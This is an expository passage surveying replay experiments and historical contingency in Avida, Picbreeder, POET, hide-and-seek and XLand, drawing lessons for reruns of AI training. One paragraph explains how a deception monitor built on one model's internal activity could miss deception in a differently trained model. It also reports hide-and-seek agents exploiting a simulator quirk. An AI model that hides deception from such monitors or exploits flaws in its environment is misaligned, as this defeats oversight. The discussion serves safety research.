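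Bundy and colleagues also varied the length of the history. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logical operations. They took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time). The longest histories averaged about 66,000 generations, nearly as many as the whole LTEE. Each of the 30 genotypes then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the original 38 operations and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

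The researchers separated the effects of adaptation, chance and history in the same way as in the maltose experiment. In the environment that kept the old rewards, adaptation contributed several times as much as history to the final fitness of populations with the shortest past, but history contributed as much as adaptation or slightly more in those with the longest. In the environment with only new rewards, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand updates, even in populations with the longest past. For all ten original populations, the length of the past affected adaptation more in the first environment than in the second, which would happen by chance about once in 500 experiments.

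Bundy and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the organisms could carry over. Where the old operations were still rewarded, populations kept the skills they had evolved and remained different from one another. Where those operations were no longer rewarded, most of the differences stopped affecting fitness. Bundy and colleagues' claim that the longer history constrained adaptation may be overstated, because they measured adaptation as improvement in the new environment. Populations with a long past already performed many of the rewarded operations when they arrived, so they had less room to improve.

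Selection hardly acted on genome length, and history and chance explained most of its variation in both environments. The initial differences between populations persisted, and they were larger when the populations had longer histories.

A developer who builds a successor from an existing model usually keeps most of the old objectives and adds some new ones. If trained networks behave like these populations, differences between predecessors are most likely to survive this kind of change, and more training before the objectives change would make those differences larger.

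The contents of an earlier environment can matter as much as its duration. O'Donnell and colleagues evolved 30 Avida populations in which predators could appear and 30 in which they could not. They then exposed descendants of both kinds to the same new predators for about 500 generations. When the two groups of descendants competed afterward, the prey with a history of predation almost always won.

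O'Donnell and colleagues founded the second stage of the experiment from only one prey population of each kind, making 90 populations from each. All 180 therefore descend from two runs, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of past predators from other differences between those runs. The same problem can easily arise with AI models, when someone trains one model under each of two recipes, tests both many times, and attributes every difference to the recipes. Determining whether the recipes caused the differences would require more training runs of each.

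### A complex function lost and regained

Digital organisms can evolve functions that need many instructions working together. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used complete records of descent to trace how this happens. The first organisms able to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but many earlier mutations were also crucial. No particular intermediate stage was essential, and some of the mutations that led to the function had been harmful when they appeared.

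If many routes lead to a function, a population that loses it should often be able to evolve it again. Yedid tested this in Avida with EQU, a function that compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they match (*Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, 2007; published with Ofria and Lenski in 2008). He let communities of digital organisms evolve, then caused a mass extinction by sharply reducing their resources for a time. EQU disappeared from many communities and later came back in some of them.

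Whether EQU came back depended on whether it had evolved before the extinction, but it often came back in lineages that had never had it. To find out how much its return depended on the survivors, Yedid founded new populations from single organisms that were alive at the end of the extinction. Some founders were the most common surviving members of the group that had once had EQU. Others were the ancestors of the organisms that later regained it.

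The EQU function was quite likely to evolve again even when the founder came from a community that had failed to regain it the first time. The actual ancestors did not always do better than the other founders. Many of the original failures therefore look more like bad luck than a lasting loss of potential. The new versions of EQU reused varying amounts of the old code, often a good deal of it. The runs converged on the same function, but the code that performs it differed from case to case.

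### Forking a search at every generation

Yedid's replays started from the survivors of a single crisis. Starting replays from every generation of a run can show how the chance of an outcome changes during the run. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) set out a method for this in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* and tried it on a small programming problem. Instead of Avida, they used ordinary evolutionary search, in which the software scores programs and chooses parents.

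Researchers using this method first choose an outcome and a run that reached it. Rare outcomes are the most informative. If all 50 runs with the same setup solve a problem, success was almost certain from the start, and no later event needs explaining. Ferguson and Lalejini chose a problem that their system rarely solved. Programs had to classify whole numbers as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Each population contained 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right, and a full solution also had to pass 1,000 cases the search had not used.

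Of 1,000 populations started from random programs, only three (0.3%) found a solution. In 529 of the populations, the best program reached exactly 75% and got no further.

The next step is to record the run's history. Of their 1,000 populations, Ferguson and Lalejini did this only for the three successful ones, Populations A, B and C, by rerunning them with the original seeds and saving the whole population at every generation. They recommend saving whole populations where possible, because a fork that starts from one representative program leaves out its competitors. This matters especially when programs are scored against one another, as game-playing agents are.

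For each population, they then started 100 forks from every generation up to the one that produced the solution. Each fork had a new seed but otherwise the same settings. It ran until generation 200, so a fork from generation 50 had 150 generations left. A generation's potentiation is the share of its forks that succeeded.

| Population and generation | Best program's fitness, before and after | Forks that succeeded, before and after |
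|---|---|---|
| A, generation 28 | 48% to 75% | little change |
| A, generation 39 | 75% to 75% | 1% to 40% |
| B, generation 93 | 75% to 76% | 5% to 62% |

The most noticeable change in Population A's fitness came at generation 28, when its best program improved greatly, but this barely changed the chance of a solution. The decisive event came at generation 39, while the fitness curve was flat. At that point Population A looked like one of the 529 populations stuck at 75%, but its chance of success was more than a hundred times that of a new run. By generation 57 a solution was practically certain, although the population did not produce one until generation 75.

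Sampling error cannot explain jumps of this size, because with 100 forks an estimate near 50% has a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin matters for smaller movements, such as Population B's early fluctuations between 0% and 13%.

Population C's fitness rose past 75% while its chance of success did not rise and at times fell substantially. The largest rise in its chance of success came at generation 170, when its best program was already passing 99% of the training cases, and the same event led directly to the solution. The deadline may explain part of the fall, since forks from later generations have less time to succeed. Blount avoided this effect by giving all his flask replays the same number of generations, but his figures then measure something slightly different, namely what a population can do in a fixed time.

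Choosing successful populations guarantees that the chance of success will rise overall, because it is 100% once a solution exists. Over all possible continuations of a run it does not rise on average. If O is a solution by generation 200 and s(t) is the population at generation t, then

P(O | s(t)) = average of P(O | s(t+1)) over everything that could happen in the next generation.

So if Population A's true chance of reaching a solution was 1% at generation 38, there was at most a one-in-forty chance that it would rise to 40% or more by the next generation.

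Testing a saved state from an AI system's training can show that an ability is absent, but not how likely further training is to produce it. A flat score is no evidence that this likelihood has stayed the same.

### One harmful mutation that made learning likely

Researchers can know the generation of a jump without knowing its cause. In Populations B and C, the dominant line of descent gained two mutations at the decisive generation. In Population A it gained none, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the population or in which programs happened to reproduce. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest following up with engineered replays, which start from altered states. If two mutations appeared together, researchers can build versions with only one of them and fork each. Leon and colleagues did something similar when they inserted the citrate gene into bacteria from different dates, though they measured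 its immediate effect on fitness.

In an earlier Avida study, *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) went further towards finding causes. They rewarded organisms for following a path of forward moves and left and right turns. At each step, an organism could read a number that indicated the correct move. Each organism got new random numbers for left and right at birth, so its genome could not encode them. But every path had a left turn before its first right turn, so an organism could follow the path perfectly by storing the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treating any other unfamiliar number as "right".

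Only 16 of 200 populations evolved and kept this kind of learning. Another 140 settled on a cruder strategy of guessing the turn and backing up after a wrong guess. Ferguson and Ofria replayed four of the successful lineages. They started 50 populations from every 50th step along each lineage, identified the stretch where the chance of evolving this learning rose most, and then started 50 more from each step in that stretch.

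| Lineage | Step with the largest jump | Change in the chance of learning | Immediate effect on fitness | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | up to 92% | none | 537 |
| B | 104 | 44% to 80% | helpful | 195 |
| C | 279 | up 64 points | harmful | 305 |
| D | 548 | up 50 points | none | 556 |

The harmful mutation at step 279 of lineage C raised the chance of learning more than any other mutation. Before it, the organisms could learn on some paths, but they relied on checking whether one number was smaller than another, which worked only when the left number was smaller. The mutation changed this to a check for equality, which at first destroyed what learning they had. Six steps later, another mutation combined with it to raise fitness well above the old level, and reliable learning followed 20 steps after that.

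The chance of learning could also fall along a lineage that eventually succeeded. In lineage A, a mutation at step 432 raised the chance above 50%, but by step 480 it had dropped back to 20%. The organisms had machinery that stored the number for a left turn but did not yet use it. This machinery did not improve fitness, so selection did not preserve it, and later mutations dismantled it.

With only 50 forks per step, estimates near 50% on these curves can be off by about 14 percentage points, but the largest jumps are well beyond that. However, Ferguson and Ofria studied only four lineages and chose them mainly because they were short, which could favour sudden jumps. Ferguson (2024) later reported in a doctoral dissertation that every lineage studied had such mutations.

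### Limits of replay experiments

Ferguson and Lalejini point out that researchers can use replays only to analyse a search afterwards, not to steer it as it runs, because measuring the potential of a state takes longer than letting the run finish. Replays also need at least one run that reached the outcome. If every fork from every generation fails, the estimated chance is zero throughout, and the forks don't show which states came closer. The method therefore can't be used to study a dangerous behaviour that no run has yet shown.

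Replaying takes a lot of computing even for small problems. Populations A, B and C required about 36,700 forks, which together ran for roughly 24 times as many generations as the 1,000 original runs combined. Ferguson and Lalejini think the method is probably impractical where a single run already needs a lot of computing. Researchers can reduce the work by forking from a few widely spaced states first, then filling in the intervals where the chance changed most. Ferguson and Ofria did this, but they would have missed any rise that reversed before the next state they sampled.

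It is also unknown whether an event that made success likely in one population would do so in another. Ferguson and Lalejini leave this question open, along with whether findings carry over between evolutionary systems. The cases so far give little reason to expect that it would. Of the mutations behind the four largest jumps in the learning study, two had no immediate effect, one helped and one did harm, and learning followed 8 to 91 steps later. Ferguson and Ofria found no feature that would have distinguished these mutations from ordinary ones when they occurred.

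## Picbreeder: the same picture reached by different histories

Yedid's digital organisms often regained a lost function using partly different code. Neural networks can also produce the same output in different ways. Some of the clearest examples come from Picbreeder, a website where the public bred pictures from 2008 until around 2016. Each picture is the complete output of one small network, so researchers can confirm that two networks behave alike and then compare how they work inside.

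A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software copied the parents' networks with random changes, mixed them if there were several, and showed the next 15 pictures. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and anyone could then breed from it. The site set no goal, so selection depended on people's tastes instead of the score used in most evolutionary searches.

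Each network takes the position of one pixel and computes its colour:

(hue, saturation, brightness) = f(x, y, d)

Here x and y are the pixel's coordinates and d is its distance from the centre. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. A lineage starts with a very small network, and the evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. Some neurons compute waves or bell curves, so a single neuron can make a pattern repeat or mirror it from left to right.

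### Stepping stones

Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, yet visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, mostly without aiming for them. A stepping stone is an earlier find that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog, an eye and a face. Someone who wanted a car and kept only the most car-like pictures would probably have discarded the face.

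The best-known example is a skull, whose ancestry appears in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). Left-right symmetry arose early in its lineage, between iterations 20 and 36, followed by a face with eyes and a mouth, and then the skull. Each descendant could build on the parts of the network that produced the symmetry. Nobody has forked this lineage, so its ancestry does not show whether a skull needed early symmetry or how likely a skull became once symmetry had appeared.

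In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's algorithm with finished Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no person choosing which images to breed. Earle and colleagues describe that search as a failure, and Kumar and colleagues report that its networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The idea of stepping stones has since influenced many open-ended searches, including some that evolve agents and their environments together.

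### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a network trained to draw the skull would work like the one people had bred. They first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then kept that architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 image. After 100,000 training steps, the trained network's skull looked the same as the original.

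The two networks looked very different inside. The researchers drew each neuron's response to every pixel as a small picture. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the picture match only in the final output.

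The researchers also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained copy, such changes distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print, trying to show both networks at their best, and released the full set with their code.

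They describe the trained copy as having a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what could be a single rule, such as symmetry, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. In the evolved version of another Picbreeder picture, an apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the rest of the picture, while in the trained copy a weight that changes the apple's size also alters the stem.

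A small example, adapted from Lehman and Stanley (2026), *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, shows how fracture can be invisible from outside. Here are two ways to compute the absolute value of x:

- Unified: y = k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]
- Fractured: y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

If k, a and b all equal 1, the formulas agree for every x. Changing k tilts both sides together and keeps the graph symmetrical, while changing a tilts only the right side.

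Kumar and colleagues checked two other explanations for the disorder. It persisted when they used a more standard type of neuron, and when they examined combinations of neurons in case the orderly features were spread across several.

The comparison covers only three pictures, the skull, a butterfly and the apple. One pair is enough to show that networks with practically the same output can differ greatly inside, but three cannot show how common this is. The cause is also uncertain, because the evolved networks grew gradually, had no fixed target and depended on human taste, and the copies were trained differently in all these respects. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which a network acquires its features matters a great deal, but they acknowledge that NEAT's contribution is not well understood. Because the two networks in each pair were produced by different methods, the comparison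 also cannot show how much two runs of the same method would differ.

The evidence is much weaker for the broader hypothesis that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the idea that it had separate procedures for the two cases, but nobody looked inside the model to check, and GPT-4 did not make the mistake.

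### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an independent group, challenge how general the contrast is. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, they call the earlier evidence limited because the pictures came from a human-curated process. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of its neurons became symmetrical, although the network never became as orderly as the original.

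They also trained larger networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To measure order, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut down by three standard methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder pictures. Networks cut down by their own method always scored above zero, and scored highest at a particular number of layers for each picture. So the disorder that Kumar and colleagues found depends partly on the network's architecture and is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent.

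Do and colleagues also argue that orderly solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions as networks get wider, which would be a problem for larger successors. But training does not sample solutions uniformly at random, so the share alone does not determine how likely training is to produce an orderly one.

Two of the original authors, Joel Lehman and Stanley, have also found that gradient descent can do better. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors trained one network to draw the butterfly while a second tried to compress the activity of the first network's neurons into very few numbers and then reconstruct it. The first network was penalised for activity the second could not reconstruct well, which pushed it towards regular patterns. The successful networks had more symmetrical neurons than ordinary trained copies, but drew the butterfly's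 small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that an open-ended search may not be necessary.

Their results were not always consistent, and they report that the seed could affect how orderly a network became. This finding is more relevant to reruns than the original comparison is, because it concerns different runs of the same procedure. They do not report how often each seed succeeded, so the size of the effect is unknown.

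Sheppard and colleagues also describe the evidence from large language models as mixed. Other researchers have found orderly internal structures for colours and days of the week. But in another study, GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when they were reworded without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest models may represent a topic in a more orderly way when they have seen more data about it.

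### When identical networks learn something new

Networks that produce the same picture but differ internally can come to behave differently after more training. Lehman and Stanley took the Picbreeder networks for the same three pictures, along with gradient-trained copies. They trained each network on only one region of its picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original. After repeating this 30 times, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

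The evolved networks kept the rest of the picture largely intact, while the copies degraded visibly. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Lehman and Stanley had searched for the size, depth and training settings that worked best for the copies. The advantage disappeared when they trained the networks to add an X to one side of the skull, a change that did not fit the evolved network's structure.

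Most of the variations came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, and this may have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make two more, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved skull network still forgot less, although the variations they tried this way did not all work equally well.

This is close to the historical difference experiment in biology, except that the networks start with nearly identical behaviour. If the same is true of larger models, two of them could pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same further training.

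### Vision-language models as the choosers

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder in 2026 and replaced its human visitors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, the model saw up to 100 pictures from a shared archive and either chose one to breed from or started from scratch. After 20 generations it had to publish a picture. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and they ran each setting with six seeds.

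They compared the archives on four measures. Noun match measures how well the best picture for each of 1,824 everyday nouns fits that noun. Visual spread measures how varied the pictures are, and caption spread measures how varied their AI-written captions are. Tree balance measures how evenly the archive's family tree branches.

| Who chose | Noun match | Visual spread | Caption spread | Tree balance |
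|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

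With default settings, the model produced recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its archives were hardly more varied than those from random choices. The model's archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same forms, and it kept breeding from the same few pictures. It also seemed to take smaller steps. It too reached a car, but by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

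Replacing a quarter of the model's actions within sessions with random ones made the archives more varied without making the pictures less recognisable. Replacing more than a quarter made the pictures less recognisable.

More memory did not consistently improve the results. A model shown only the current pictures published many duplicates. The default settings also showed it the previous step, which gave the best noun match. Extending its memory from one step to ten made the archives less recognisable and less varied. Memory of the whole session restored the variety of the captions, but the instructions in that setting also called for novel pictures, so the improvement may have had little to do with memory.

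To make the agents differ, the researchers gave them short personality descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke campfire smoke. Ten personalities helped little, but a thousand raised caption spread slightly above the human level. That figure probably overstates how varied these archives were, because 10–20% of their images were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, which seem to have received unusually varied captions.

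The six seeds are true reruns, and their overall scores were very close. For the default setting, the standard error of visual spread was 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.067 between the model and people. When the model had a ten-step memory, several runs filled up with near-photographic soda cans seen from above, which were almost entirely absent under other settings. That setting made the cans likely, though someone who saw only one of those runs might have thought they were an accident.

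The experiment as a whole is not a rerun of Picbreeder, because a model replaced the human choosers. Earle and colleagues also instructed the model to evolve pictures of familiar objects, whereas the original site's users had no set goal. They fixed the length of sessions because the model otherwise published too quickly. Human sessions varied widely in length, with half lasting 11 generations or fewer and one lasting 765. Only one human archive exists, so nobody knows how much a second crowd's pictures would have differed.

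One of the model-driven runs also produced a skull, though a cruder one. When the researchers varied the weights of the network that generates it, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye. The network's internals seem to fall between those of the human-bred skull and the trained copy.

### Inspecting one network to learn about another

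Changing a certain weight in the evolved skull's network opens the mouth. The trained copy has the same architecture and draws the same picture, but the researchers found no weight in it with a comparably clean effect. Comparing the two outputs at all 65,536 pixels would not have revealed this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two internal representations can be equivalent on observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

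The same caution applies to safety tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. Suppose a developer finds a pattern of activity that accompanies deception in one model and builds a monitor around it. A model from a second training run might give the same answers on every test but represent deception differently, so the monitor could miss it. The developer would have to validate the monitor again on the new model.

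## Agents trained in generated worlds: POET, hide-and-seek and XLand

In Picbreeder, the task was always to draw a picture. Other open-ended searches also generate the tasks their agents train on, and usually adjust those tasks to what the agents can already do, so an early accident can also change later training. The best-known of these systems date from 2019 to 2023. Most were run in full only a few times because they were expensive to train, so we know more about what happens within a run than about how runs differ.

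### How POET makes courses and walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged robots to cross two-dimensional obstacle courses. A small neural network controls each robot's hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with at least 230 points.

A few numbers describe each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. POET starts with flat ground and a walker with random weights, and then repeats three operations:

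- **Making courses.** POET randomly changes the numbers of courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It discards a new course if the walker that would inherit it scores below 50, which means the course is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. When the list is full, each new course displaces the oldest.
- **Training.** Each walker trains on its own course. The method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's weights and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best.
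- **Transfer.** POET regularly tries walkers from other courses on each course. If one of them does better, immediately or after one training step, a copy of it replaces the current walker.

Transfer between courses helped one walker find a better gait. On flat ground, it had learned to move forward on its knees. At iteration 400 (an iteration is one pass through the loop), POET created a new course with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker began training there. It kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer. It never stood up, and scored 309.

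### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a walker could learn POET's hard courses without POET. They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same training method and five seeds. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

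A second control gave the walkers a curriculum. Each walker began on flat ground and moved through steadily harder courses towards a target course that POET had solved. It had as much computation as POET had used on the whole line of courses leading to that target. Wang and colleagues chose 18 targets from three POET runs, at three levels of difficulty, and made five attempts at each. The curriculum often worked at the lowest level but fell well short at the two higher ones.

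The walker's body, the reward, the training method and the final course were all the same. The main difference was what the walkers had trained on earlier. This is good evidence for causal dependence in Beatty's sense, but it does not show that POET found the only workable path, because the control used only one simple kind of curriculum.

The controls are also little help in predicting what another POET run would produce. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, so POET could not fail the test. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. The three runs did have a broad result in common, since all of them solved courses at every level of difficulty. But the published comparisons are mainly between POET and its controls, so they don't show whether walkers from one run could cross the hardest courses from another.

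Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without transfer, and none of these runs solved a course at the highest level. Transfer reduces contingency by making each course depend less on the luck of its own walker, as in the kneeling example, but it also increases contingency by letting one lucky walker's habits spread through the run. The three full runs had nearly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a walker, and about half succeeded.

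### Five runs of Enhanced POET

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) generated the ground's shape with a small network of the kind that drew Picbreeder's pictures, which allowed a much wider range of courses than the original system. It also tightened the rule for transfers. The share of transfer attempts that replaced a walker fell from 50% to 22%, while POET solved courses of similar difficulty and variety with about a fifth less computation. Noise in the scores had probably caused many of the earlier replacements.

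The new version also measures novelty differently. It tries all current and archived walkers on a new course and ranks them by score. The course counts as novel if this ranking differs from the rankings on other courses. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground, but may do best among high stumps. Novelty therefore depends on the walkers a run already has, so the same course could count as novel in one run and redundant in another.

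They repeated the controls on a larger scale. From each of five runs with different seeds, they took one course each from the early, middle and late parts of the run, choosing the one with the lowest initial score. They attempted each of the 15 courses with two training methods, using each method both directly and through a curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape. With five seeds for each combination, there were 300 control runs. The controls solved early courses, but on the late ones direct training solved none and the curriculum did significantly worse than POET.

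To compare progress, they counted the new courses that each run created and eventually solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in that run. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept rising almost steadily until the runs ended at 60,000. The published graph shows the median of five runs with a 95% confidence band, but the text gives no totals for individual runs. Even runs with identical totals could have solved different courses.

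The walkers were mostly specialists. When the researchers tested each walker from one run on that run's first 80 solved courses, most had limited success even on courses older than their own. If specialists are typical, the walkers a run produces depend heavily on the courses it happened to create.

### Hide-and-seek and its six stages

An agent's opponents can also supply its tasks. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. They used self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves. This method also produced strong players of two-sided games such as Dota 2. Each time one team learns a successful strategy, the other faces a new problem.

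The hiders scored a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move. Agents could drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so. The strategies appeared in this order:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts from boxes and locked them.
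3. About 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb into the forts.
4. About 10 million games after that, hiders moved the ramps away and locked them before the seekers could move.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort.
6. Hiders locked every box they were not using before they built a fort.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In the fifth, agents exploit a quirk of the simulation that lets them push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. Tests at 200 million games would have shown stable behaviour and no sign of this exploit.

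They trained the main version with three seeds, plotted each run separately and described a single sequence of stages for all three. They give only one approximate time for each stage, so the text does not show how much the timing varied between seeds. Three runs are also too few to rule out other sequences.

The order probably recurs because each strategy is useful only once its predecessor exists. Seekers have little reason to use ramps until hiders build forts to climb into, and riding boxes helps only after the hiders have locked the ramps away. In Beatty's terms, the later strategies depend causally on the earlier ones, but the sequence is fairly predictable.

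Changes to the training setup had much larger effects. The standard batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the weights, was 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it barely changed the number of games needed to reach the fourth stage, but training never converged at 16,000 or 8,000. When each agent had its own network, all six stages still appeared, though training took more games.

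Less varied worlds also produced fewer stages:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
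| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Agents still went through all six stages when Baker and colleagues kept the random walls but reduced the other kinds of variety. In two of the settings with no walls and one agent per team, the hiders learned to run away while using a box as a movable shield.

In another game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Before the seekers could move, however, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers then varied the penalty for hiders who went near the outer walls. The trapping strategy appeared in every version, but the training it needed ranged from 35 billion to 140 billion samples. With no penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers, and with a constant penalty, the hiders used a box to push the seekers from a distance.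 Because the penalties differed, these versions were not reruns, but the broad strategy was more repeatable than its timing or details.

### XLand and its five generations

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system that varies the world, the goals and the other players together. Agents move around three-dimensional worlds, which they see in first person. A task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the other players' policies, the trained rules by which they choose actions. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while being near a yellow one. An agent scores for every moment its goal is satisfied.

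Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. The generator therefore proposes a task and plays it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if all three conditions hold:

- the agent seldom gets a high score
- the agent reliably beats the random player
- the random player does badly.

Each agent in a population has its own thresholds for these conditions, and therefore its own mix of tasks. From time to time the system compares agents across a range of easy and hard tasks. If one agent is at least as good as another throughout the range and better in at least one part of it, a copy of it replaces the other. The copy has the better agent's weights and mix of tasks, with small random changes to the thresholds and other settings. Agents in one population therefore share much of their history and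 are not independent runs.

Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents. After each generation, they chose the best agent as a teacher, and the next generation learned partly by imitating its choices, a method called distillation. The teacher also joined the pool of other players. The first two generations earned rewards for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration, and the last three trained for ordinary reward. The final agent scored above zero on every test task that a human could solve.

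All five generations belong to a single lineage, so together they count as one complete run. The paper also includes training runs with parts of the method removed, but the spread on the graphs of those runs is between the best and worst agents in a population. It does not show how much five new generations would differ from the original five.

As with the digital prey that all descended from two runs, more tests of the final agent cannot make up for the lack of other lineages. Suppose researchers train k separate lineages and give the final agent of each the same number of independent tests, n. The uncertainty in the average result is then

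variance of the average = (variance between lineages) / k + (variance between tests) / (k × n)

More tests reduce only the second term. With k = 1, the first term stays at full size, and nobody can estimate it from the data.

This matters most for the paper's findings on cooperation. Stooke and colleagues took 13 saved states from the fifth generation and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. In one game, each player could pursue a goal with or without conflicting with the other player's goal. Later states avoided conflict more often, but this did not generally improve their scores. In a version of Chicken, a game in which players either cooperate or try to dominate, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on. It was also more likely to dominate very early versions of itself.

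These results describe that lineage well, but they are weak evidence about what the same training procedure would produce in another run. Traits that selection did not act on directly varied most among the *E. coli* populations, and conflict avoidance may be such a trait because it had little effect on the score. A second lineage might reach the same scores but be less cooperative.

### AdA and what a teacher passes on

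*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand with hidden rules that agents must discover by experiment. For example, two objects might disappear when they touch and a new one appear in their place. The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. It can improve within minutes without any change to its weights, about as quickly as trained human players.

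The team chose tasks from a large pool in two ways. One resembles XLand's filter but compares AdA with a player that does nothing. The other trains AdA only on an archive of tasks where it seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. New tasks drawn at random from the pool can replace the least useful ones.

For its first four billion steps, AdA also learned partly by distillation, imitating a smaller teacher agent that the team had trained from scratch with nearly the same procedure. The team says this helps AdA overcome harmful internal representations from early training. Distillation copies behaviour without copying weights, so a student may avoid some chance flaws in its teacher's network but still learn the teacher's behavioural tendencies. Students of one teacher are therefore not independent samples of the training procedure, even if each starts with a different seed.

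### How a task generator can enlarge an accident

Suppose the same training method is run twice and, by chance, one walker learns to jump gaps slightly sooner while the other learns to climb stumps. A generator that offers tasks within the agent's reach will give the first walker more gaps and the second more stumps. Practice widens the difference, which changes the next tasks again. If the set of tasks were fixed, both walkers would keep training on the same mix.

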